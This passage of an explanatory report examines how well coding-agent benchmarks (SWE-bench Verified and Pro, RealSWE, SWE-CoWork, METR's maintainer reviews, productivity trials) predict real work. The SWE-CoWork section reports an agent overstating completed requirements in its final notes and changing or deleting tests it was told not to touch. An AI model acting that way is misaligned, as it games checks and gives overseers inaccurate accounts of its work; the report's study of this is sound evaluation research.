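| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | `get_annotation` in pylint | Lowers them |
| Description leaves out what the tests check | Three SymPy bugs, one described | Lowers them |
| Description misleads | One space or two in Open Library | Lowers them |
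| Tests check too little | Registration without an email in NodeBB | Raises them |
| Contamination | `edit_only` in Django | Raises them |
| Fix available in the project's history | Agents copying it on Pro | Raises them |

Most of the flaws that OpenAI found are ones that lower scores, but its method made those flaws easier to find, so the audits do not prove that real-repository benchmarks make models look worse than they are. The audit of Verified examined only tasks that o3 often failed. o3 would usually pass a task with a very weak test, so such a task would not have been in the sample. The audit of Pro drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose a test that is too strict than one that is too lenient.

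The number of broken tasks also can't be converted directly into a correction. A model's true success rate on the benchmark would be

reported score + correct solutions that failed − bad solutions that passed

and no audit has measured the last two terms. Doing so would mean taking one model's solutions and having people judge all of them, passes and failures alike. A flawed task doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. A model might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or write a complete solution even though the tests would have accepted half of one.

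The formula limits how much each kind of error can distort a score. When GPT-5 scored 23.3% on Pro, unfair tests could in principle have lowered its score by up to 76.7 points. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, cites a record of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of scores reported by developers themselves. At that level, counting correct solutions that failed could add at most 10.1 points, whereas removing bad solutions that passed could subtract far more. The complaint that strict tests lower models' scores was a strong one in 2025, but the possible effect on the best models is now much smaller.

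An 89.9% score also means Opus 5.5 failed only about 74 of the 731 tasks. So it passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents called broken, or at least 175 of the 249 by the engineers' count. Some of those have weak tests. To pass the rest, Opus 5.5 must have filled in details missing from the descriptions, through guesswork or prior knowledge.

Strict tests and contamination push scores in opposite directions, but even if these errors cancelled out on average, they could still distort comparisons between models. OpenAI found signs that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the pylint task, while a model that programs better but has never seen that name fails.

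Even a solution that deserves to pass may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review solutions that had passed Verified, and the maintainers judged many of them not good enough.

### Public and private code

Scale's commercial set comes closest to testing models on code that none of them has seen. Its 276 tasks come from the private repositories of 18 start-ups. The table compares scores on this set with scores on the public set. The 2025 scores are the results from Deng and colleagues that seem to share the same tight limits. The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs, and the 2026 private scores come from two copies of Scale's leaderboard, one by Morph in September and one by Wombatech in June.

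| Model | Year | Public | Private | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
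| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model did worse on private code than on public code. The gaps haven't shrunk in points, but they have shrunk relative to the scores. The 2025 models lost between about a fifth and a half of their public score, and the 2026 models lost between about a tenth and a quarter. There are only 276 private tasks, so the margin of error on a private score is up to plus or minus 6 points. The 4.8-point gap for Opus 4.6 could therefore be chance, although the 15.7-point gap for GPT-5.4 almost certainly isn't.

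Under similar limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on public code and 9.1% on private code. Its 42.7% on Scale's public leaderboard comes from a run with far looser limits, so comparing that figure with the private score would exaggerate the gap.

The gap could mean that models benefit from having seen the public projects, or that start-up code is harder to work with, perhaps because it has less documentation or more unusual conventions. Scale's held-out set, which contains unreleased tasks from other open-source projects, could help to separate the two. If models did as badly there as on the start-up code, memorised tasks would be a likely explanation, although the projects themselves are still public. Scale has not published those results. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so the private ones may also have unfair tests, and outsiders can't check.

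In September 2026, a more alarming figure for private code went around. The New Stack, a technology news site, ran the headline that AI's best coding agent "fails 60% of the time", and blogs such as claudenews (2026), in *The benchmark that should make everyone pause*, picked it up. The number comes from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). (A separate academic benchmark has almost the same name, RealSWE.)

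Specific Labs licensed code from real companies and tested eight agents on it. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first with a 38.8% success rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

One of the tasks is a harder version of the invoice program, and `add_tax` would be a tiny part of the solution. A company's invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to fix this before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Some customers are exempt no matter how the business handles tax. The fix also has to report each sale to the tax service once the invoice is settled.

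This is much closer to professional work than a two-character fix to a username pattern, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on every task, for 80 attempts per agent. However, repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence of how an agent would do on another. If an agent either always or never solved a given task, the standard error of a 38.8% score would be √(0.388 × 0.612 / 10), or about 15 points, and the margin of error would be about 30 points either way. Real agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so the true margin is probably narrower, but ten tasks are too few to establish a general failure rate for private code.

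OpenAI has published estimates for its own staff's work, which is also private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and the tasks include more than programming, but they suggest that any single failure rate for private code would be out of date within months and wrong for most kinds of task.

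### Repository benchmarks in late 2026

DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench (which sets command-line tasks and isn't limited to repositories) are now more common at model launches, but Verified and Pro are still in use. Anthropic reported scores on both for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, before OpenAI's second audit.

These are recent scores for two of the leading models on benchmarks that use real repositories:

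| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 89.9% | – |
| DeepSWE | 75.2% | – |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Real-SWE | – | 33.8% |

Opus 5.5 scores from 45.5% to 89.9%, although all these benchmarks use real projects and let it work as an agent. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between hand-made and real classes in the RealClassEval experiments. Whether a task comes from a real repository is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is. The scoring also differs, since ExpertCrowd-SWE and FrontierCode give partial credit and SWE-bench doesn't.

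FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its criteria based on whether they would accept a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. The larger tasks separated models that had looked similar. Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on the older version and leads by 17 on the new one.

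In July, OpenAI asked for tasks that experienced programmers write specifically as tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) comes closest to this, with 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for 87 real projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines.

Its main advance is that it checks its own graders. Every grader must give the reference solution full marks and an untouched repository zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly judge extra solutions, some of which are valid alternatives to the reference solution and others lazy or deliberately deceptive. A valid alternative would have exposed the pylint test that requires `get_annotation`, and a lazy solution would have exposed the NodeBB tests that always supply an email address. To limit contamination, Pigott released only 24 of the tasks.

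Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is a poor guide to how it would do on an ordinary change request. The models' ranking also changes between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE but trails it by 5 on Real-SWE's ten tasks.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all such benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on only the tasks that look clean. For Verified, the second score would at least show how much of a model's 95% depends on the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed.

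## From passing tests to acceptable work: RealSWE, SWE-CoWork and maintainer reviews

In a working project, a task may be described in one hurried sentence, or its details may be spread among several colleagues. Once the tests pass, somebody still has to decide whether the code is good enough to keep. Three studies from 2026 include these parts of the job, which SWE-bench leaves out. Agents scored about 6 points lower when given realistic requests. In a simulated company, the best agents completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Maintainers rejected a large share of the code that had passed its tests, though older models wrote that code.

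### What people type

The SWE-bench Pro task that adds Google Books to the Open Library catalogue has a 6,008-character description that mentions about 39 names from the code, according to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026). Few people give a coding agent that much detail.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examines what programmers write when they ask coding agents for help, using SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between the two. The researchers took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the 718 that the programmer had typed and that asked for new code or a bug fix. A language model, GPT-5.4, sorted the contents of each request into categories, and did the same for 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

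The table shows the categories for bug fixes. The examples describe an invented bug in the invoice program.

| Category | Example | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | `total` crashes if an item has no price | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | It should leave that item out and total the rest | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce | Run `Invoice([100, None]).total()` | 8.9% | 66.9% |
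| Environment | Python 3.12 on Windows | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Anything else | A customer reported this on Monday | 26.9% | 47.8% |

Feature requests have only three categories of information: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else. Only 8.9% of real feature requests gave a motivation, compared with 96.1% in the benchmarks. Across both kinds of task, 88% of real requests contained either the problem alone or the problem plus something from the "anything else" category, compared with 7% of benchmark descriptions.

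Sparse requests aren't necessarily short. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four SWE benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. Pasted error messages, which count as part of the problem, probably make up much of the real requests' length.

The 88% describes what people type, and agents often work from more than that. Kim and colleagues removed more than half of the 1,589 opening requests for code or bug fixes because they were not the programmer's own words. Of those removed, 523 came from Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before writing code. Such a plan is presumably much closer to a benchmark description than to a one-line request. The 88% also leaves out anything the programmer added later in the session.

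### The same task with less information

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the missing information matters. They chose 381 tasks whose descriptions covered every category and made several versions of each. GPT-5.4 split the original text into the categories without changing its wording, then rewrote it in the casual style of the real requests, leaving code and error messages alone. All the versions of a task share the same repository, reference solution and tests, so only the request differs. For the invoice bug, the two extremes would look something like this:

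```text
Benchmark style:
`total` raises a TypeError if an item on the invoice has no price.
I expected it to leave that item out and total the rest. To
reproduce, run Invoice([100, None]).total(). I am using Python 3.12
on Windows. A customer reported this on Monday.
```

Realistic style:
Fix total, it crashes with a TypeError when an item has no price.
```

An agent with only the second version could reasonably leave the item out, or refuse to total an incomplete invoice and tell the user which price is missing. Some accountants would prefer the refusal.

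One of the real tasks comes from the charting library Matplotlib. Its short version consists of the line "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0", a restatement of the symptom and a tag for one of the project's developers. The full version also describes how to trigger the bug and what the chart should do instead.

For the main comparison, each task got one short version, with or without extra details in roughly the proportions of the real requests. Seven models attempted every task three times, using a simple agent program with a limit of 100 steps:

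| Model | Original | Realistic | Change in points | Bug fixes only | Feature requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
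| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average, or about 14% of its original score. The drop is modest, so an agent that can read the repository evidently works out most of what a terse request leaves out.

The ranking changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. Only models that had started within 2 points of each other changed places, and the best model and the worst two stayed where they were. None of the seven was among the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might guess a user's intentions correctly more often, although DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, lost as many points as any of the others.

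### Which information matters

By removing one category at a time, Kim and colleagues could see which ones the agents had been using. These are the average scores of the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on the 192 bug fixes, calculated from the published results:

| Version of the request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 56.3% |
| Same information, casual wording | 56.2% |
| Without "anything else" | 54.5% |
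| Also without the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without the steps to reproduce | 54.4% |
| Problem only | 46.4% |

Casual wording made no difference. Neither did describing the environment or, more surprisingly, giving the steps to reproduce the bug, which programmers usually consider the most helpful part of a report. An agent can presumably work out how to trigger a bug by running the code, but it can't find out that way what the user wants to happen instead. Stating the desired behaviour alone added 8 points, and the two DeepSeek models gained a similar amount from it whichever other details the request contained. For feature requests, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average, mostly from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

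The tests may account for part of the 8-point drop. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-bench Pro's added lists of requirements into the descriptions before splitting the descriptions into parts. The short versions leave out desired behaviour, so they would lose most of these requirements in bug reports but keep most of them in feature requests, where they count as the feature itself. That could be one reason scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on feature requests. Some of the new failures may be reasonable solutions that the tests rejected, as when Scale removed the lists itself, though here the agents still received the names of any new functions that Pro's tests use.

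The 381 tasks also had unusually complete descriptions, so removing information took more from them than it would from a typical SWE-bench task. The 6.4-point drop may therefore be somewhat high.

Microsoft researchers Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had earlier tried something similar in *Saving SWE-Bench*, rewriting existing tasks to resemble the messages programmers send to agents. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewriting changed several properties of a request at once, so it couldn't show which of them caused a change in score.

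Fixed tests work poorly for vague requests, because the vaguer the request, the more solutions are reasonable. Snorkel AI, a company that builds training and test data, therefore has an agent adapt the tests to each solution, following instructions from experts. A test for the invoice bug could then accept either a total without the missing item or a clear refusal. However, the testing agent may make mistakes.

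### Twenty-six colleagues

Agents in RealSWE have no way to get the missing information, whereas in a company they could ask someone. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using 101 assignments in 101 real open-source repositories that cover 11 programming languages. The company is fictional, with 26 simulated colleagues who each have their own responsibilities and limited knowledge.

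An agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. It can then look through a project board, documents in several versions, old chats and past code changes, and it can message colleagues. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that the agent needs, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen's (2026) account of the benchmark for a German trade site. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note about its work.

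If the invoice program were one of these projects, the note might say only that invoices should support discounts. The accountant would know that discounts apply before tax, the sales manager would know that no discount may exceed 30%, and an old document might give the limit as 25%.

Hidden tests then decide the result. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

| Model | Test pass rate | Complete assignments |
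|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements that colleagues held.

### How 63% can become 8%

The test pass rate and the share of complete assignments can differ widely, as they did for ClassEval. SWE-CoWork's assignments are much larger than a class. Their reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average, spread over 60 files, so there are many places where a single mistake could leave an assignment incomplete.

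If an assignment has six requirements and an agent has an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six 0.63⁶ ≈ 6% of the time, which is close to the actual result.

This simple calculation doesn't fit another of Xuan's experiments, though. When GPT-6 Astra got the complete requirements at the start instead of having to ask for them, its test pass rate rose by 16 points, to nearly 79%. By the same calculation, it should have completed 0.79⁶ = 24% of the assignments, but it completed 8, the same number as before. Seed Evolving's pass rate also rose by about 16 points, and it too completed no more assignments than before.

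So the extra information fixed many individual failures but rarely fixed every failure in an assignment. With so few successes, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, though not a tripling. Astra still got something wrong in 93 of 101 assignments when the prompt included every requirement.

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

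Opus 5.5 also often identified a requirement but did not implement it properly. This accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. In 49 attempts, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

The agent's final notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 (31%) failed their tests. The instructions for 94 assignments explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, but the agent changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. Agents had done much the same when they upgraded old Java projects in FreshBrew.

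The 8% completion rate doesn't separate minor faults from serious ones, because the scoring treats a missing comma in an export file the same as a wrong total on every bill. A team might be very happy with the incomplete assignments if most were one small fix away from passing, but it might be quicker to start again if the faults were scattered and hard to find. The average test pass rate of 63% suggests that many assignments had more than one thing wrong, but it doesn't show how many were nearly finished.

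### How realistic is the company?

One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues. Cornelißen notes that the study didn't examine whether human colleagues would respond differently. They probably would, in ways that could help or hurt the agent. A real accountant who heard about the discount feature might mention the tax rule without being asked, and might come back the next day after asking the agent to wait. But the accountant might also be on holiday or misremember the rule.

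Most teams would also look at a 3,000-line change before it was finished, but the agent in SWE-CoWork works for up to eight hours and receives a verdict only at the end. Few engineers could write that much code across 60 files in a day, so the 8% would be easier to interpret alongside a score for people who had the same handoff note, colleagues and time limit.

These doubts matter less than they seem to, because the experiment with complete requirements bypasses the colleagues almost entirely. GPT-6 Astra didn't have to question anyone and still completed only 8 assignments. The low completion rate must therefore be due more to the size of the work, the agent's thoroughness and the strictness of the tests than to how well GPT-5.6 Terra imitates an accountant. The tests are the least certain of these factors, because OpenAI's audits found many unfair tests in both SWE-bench Verified and Pro,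 and a single unfair test is enough to make an assignment impossible to complete.

Results from a second simulated company look very different. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 nine-hour workdays, with 15 simulated colleagues, a company handbook and nine business systems. The scoring is as strict as in SWE-CoWork. The agent must meet every responsibility and do nothing the rules prohibit. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, although 13 of the models stayed below 20%.

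ORGWorld covers office work in general, so it is weak evidence about programming. But it shows that the best agents can keep track of many duties and other people for a whole simulated day. Neither all-or-nothing scoring nor simulated colleagues alone can explain a score of 8%.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Hidden tests can show that code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge into its main code, also care how hard the code will be to maintain.

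For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Nearly all of the solutions had passed the hidden tests. For each one, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

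The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions without knowing which changes people had written. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise code already in the project or notice patterns typical of code written by a language model.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. Reviewers disagree, and a project's standards change. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divides the agents' results by it. If maintainers accept an agent's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

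After this adjustment, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their solutions to about 23%. So the maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the code that had passed. Adjusting for their strictness towards human code lowers this to a little over 40%, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

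The human baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 solutions. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains even at the low end. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest, so it is hard to say whether the agents did worse on that project or the reviewer was stricter.

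These results also help show how often the tests give the wrong verdict in each direction, which OpenAI's audits left open. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid solutions for only one of the tasks. This suggests that few of the failures were unfair, but METR didn't choose the sample at random, and 27 tasks are too few to rule out a rate several times higher. For these models, at least, the tests seem to have accepted unmergeable code far more often than they rejected good code.

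### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections into three main types. In the invoice program, they might look like this:

- **The change doesn't solve the problem.** `total` no longer crashes when a price is missing, but it now also leaves out items that cost nothing, so free samples disappear from the invoice.
- **The change breaks other code.** To make `total` work, the agent has `add_tax` return text with a currency sign, and the yearly sales report can no longer add up the results.
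- **The code is poor.** The agent copies the tax formula into `total` when it could have called `add_tax`. Every total is right, but whoever next changes the tax rules will have to find both copies.

The first two types are failures that better tests could have caught. Tests of behaviour can't detect the third, because the program does exactly what it should.

The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted a barely larger share of solutions from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's solutions passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models of the time.

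To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy, METR also asked them how close each change was to something they could merge. About 85% of the human solutions scored at least 80% on this scale, so reaching 80% is a much easier standard than acceptance. Even by this standard, the agents' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores.

The conditions also favoured the agents in some respects. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, and METR removed any debugging files the agents left behind. The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so most of these tasks were small. METR had previously reviewed a single model's work on 18 far larger tasks, with human solutions of more than 500 lines, but the reviewers were its own staff and weren't blinded.

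All five models are old, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Opus 5.5 may well write code that maintainers like better, but the study gives little basis for a forecast. Maintainers' acceptance appeared to grow more slowly than test scores, but this trend wasn't statistically significant at the usual level and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

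### If the agent could read the review

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas people could revise their solutions until the project accepted them. The comparison based on the 68% is therefore between agents' first drafts and people's finished work. Many first drafts by good programmers would also fail a review.

METR accepts this objection and doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. It expects better instructions could fix many problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. This seems right for the third type of rejection. An agent that reads "call `add_tax` here" will almost certainly do so, and a project can put its conventions in a file that every agent reads before it starts. The agents that rewrote Bun worked under reviewers from the beginning, though those reviewers were other copies of Claude.

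It is less clear for the other two types. The agent may be able to fix the missing free samples within a minute of being told about them, but a reviewer who knows the project first has to notice the problem in code that has passed every test. The reviewer's time is part of the work the change requires. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 also often failed to implement requirements it already had, which gives some reason to doubt that agents will act on all the feedback they receive.

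METR suggests a study that would settle more of this by letting agents and people revise their work after review and comparing how long each takes to finish a change. A fair comparison would also have to count the reviewers' hours.

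## What benchmark scores tell people who choose coding tools

A company that picks a coding tool by its benchmark score assumes that the score predicts how well the tool will work on the company's own projects. The few studies that have tested this suggest that scores can separate a strong model from a weak one but are a poor guide to how much time a tool will save. A team can learn more by trying tools on work it has already finished, although a small trial provides only limited evidence.

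### How much buyers rely on scores

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, decides that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. To show that scores affect real decisions, Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

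That is almost certainly a survey by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The survey supports a weaker claim than the director's story suggests. The CIOs used external benchmarks as a first filter, then ran their own tests and asked employees for feedback. One of them said that "you still need to assess yourself". In this passage, Wang and colleagues name only one benchmark, LM Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers and isn't specifically a coding test. The CIOs also said that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy.

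So buyers who rely on a score alone may be rarer than Ganhotra's example implies, at least in large companies. A filter still matters, because buyers never try the tools it excludes.

### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

At least one study has directly tested HumanEval's predictive validity. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people each spent 35 minutes on coding tasks, either without AI or with one of seven models. Three of the models completed code as the person typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. The 17 tasks included algorithmic problems from HumanEval, data manipulation, and changes to existing code.

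The model received the task description only if the participant typed it in. This imitates real work, where the programmer has to tell the model what they want.

Without AI, people took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model, from the lowest HumanEval score to the highest:

| Model | Change in average time per task |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds |
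| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds |

The model with the lowest benchmark score was the only one that didn't save people time, so the scores had some predictive value, but they were little help in comparing the other three. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and GPT-4o, which scored highest, did no better than GPT-3.5. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

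The size of a benchmark gap was also a poor guide to how much faster people worked. In the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit. The data can't establish that, because with about 30 people per model, the true difference behind the 8% could be anything from 11% slower to 25% faster.

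AI reduced the time for data manipulation by 26% and for changing existing code by 17%, but surprisingly, people took 11% longer with AI on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. Perhaps explaining a short problem to a model takes about as long as solving it. These differences are only suggestive, since each group contains a handful of tasks.

Participants' preferences weren't a reliable guide to which models helped them. They accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, even though only the larger model saved them time. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings based on votes, such as LM Arena's, and about asking employees which tool they prefer.

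Four in five participants were students, and the models are now very old. The experiment also used short tasks in a single file, so it can't show whether HumanEval scores predict anything about work in a large repository.

### Training for one benchmark

A score is most useful if the skill it measures carries over to other tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tests whether it does, using seven open models that other developers had retrained on records of agents fixing issues like those in SWE-bench. The researchers, mostly from the software company JetBrains, compared each retrained model with its original version.

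One study uses three tests built from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the first, the model writes a missing method from its description. In the second, it completes a method whose first half it can see. In the third, it gets a file with one broken method and the resulting error report, and must find and fix the fault. Each test has 359 tasks, and Django's own test suite checks whether the code is right. The study also uses contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

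If the retraining had taught the models to program better, they should have improved on other work in Django, the project that SWE-bench Verified draws on most. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Retrained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
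| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

The models did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and better in 10. Six of the seven models became slightly better at writing methods, but six became worse at repairing them, even though they had been trained to fix bugs.

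One likely reason is that the models had learned to fix bugs as agents, searching a project and running commands over many steps, while the Django tests required an answer in one pass. Two of the models sometimes ignored the required answer format, including SWE-agent-LM-7B, whose scores collapsed. The others mostly followed it but, with one exception, still got worse at repairs. Each model made only one attempt per task, so changes of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

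The researchers also retrained two models on the Django tasks, producing six versions. Each version improved at the task it was trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. The smaller model's repair score, for example, rose from 17.8% to 41.0%, while its LiveCodeBench score barely changed.

All of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models, whose makers train them for far more than one benchmark. The researchers agree that benchmarks capture large differences between models. They warn about using them to compare models that have similar scores or are tuned for a particular job. Before any retraining, Qwen3-32B scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 7%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was better at completing Django methods, scoring 60% to Qwen3-32B's 44%. A company that wanted autocomplete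 and chose between them by SWE-bench score would have picked the model that was worse at it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

A randomised trial can measure a tool's effect on real work without a benchmark. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for which METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

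The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The time for each issue included making any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

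Across 246 issues, averaging about two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Hardly anyone expected this. For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Developers' prediction | 76 minutes |
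| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

After working with AI for months, the developers still wrongly thought it had saved them time. They weren't bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts for individual issues correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6).

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for a tool to add. The repositories were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people build up about a project. The last three factors also appear in the repository benchmarks.

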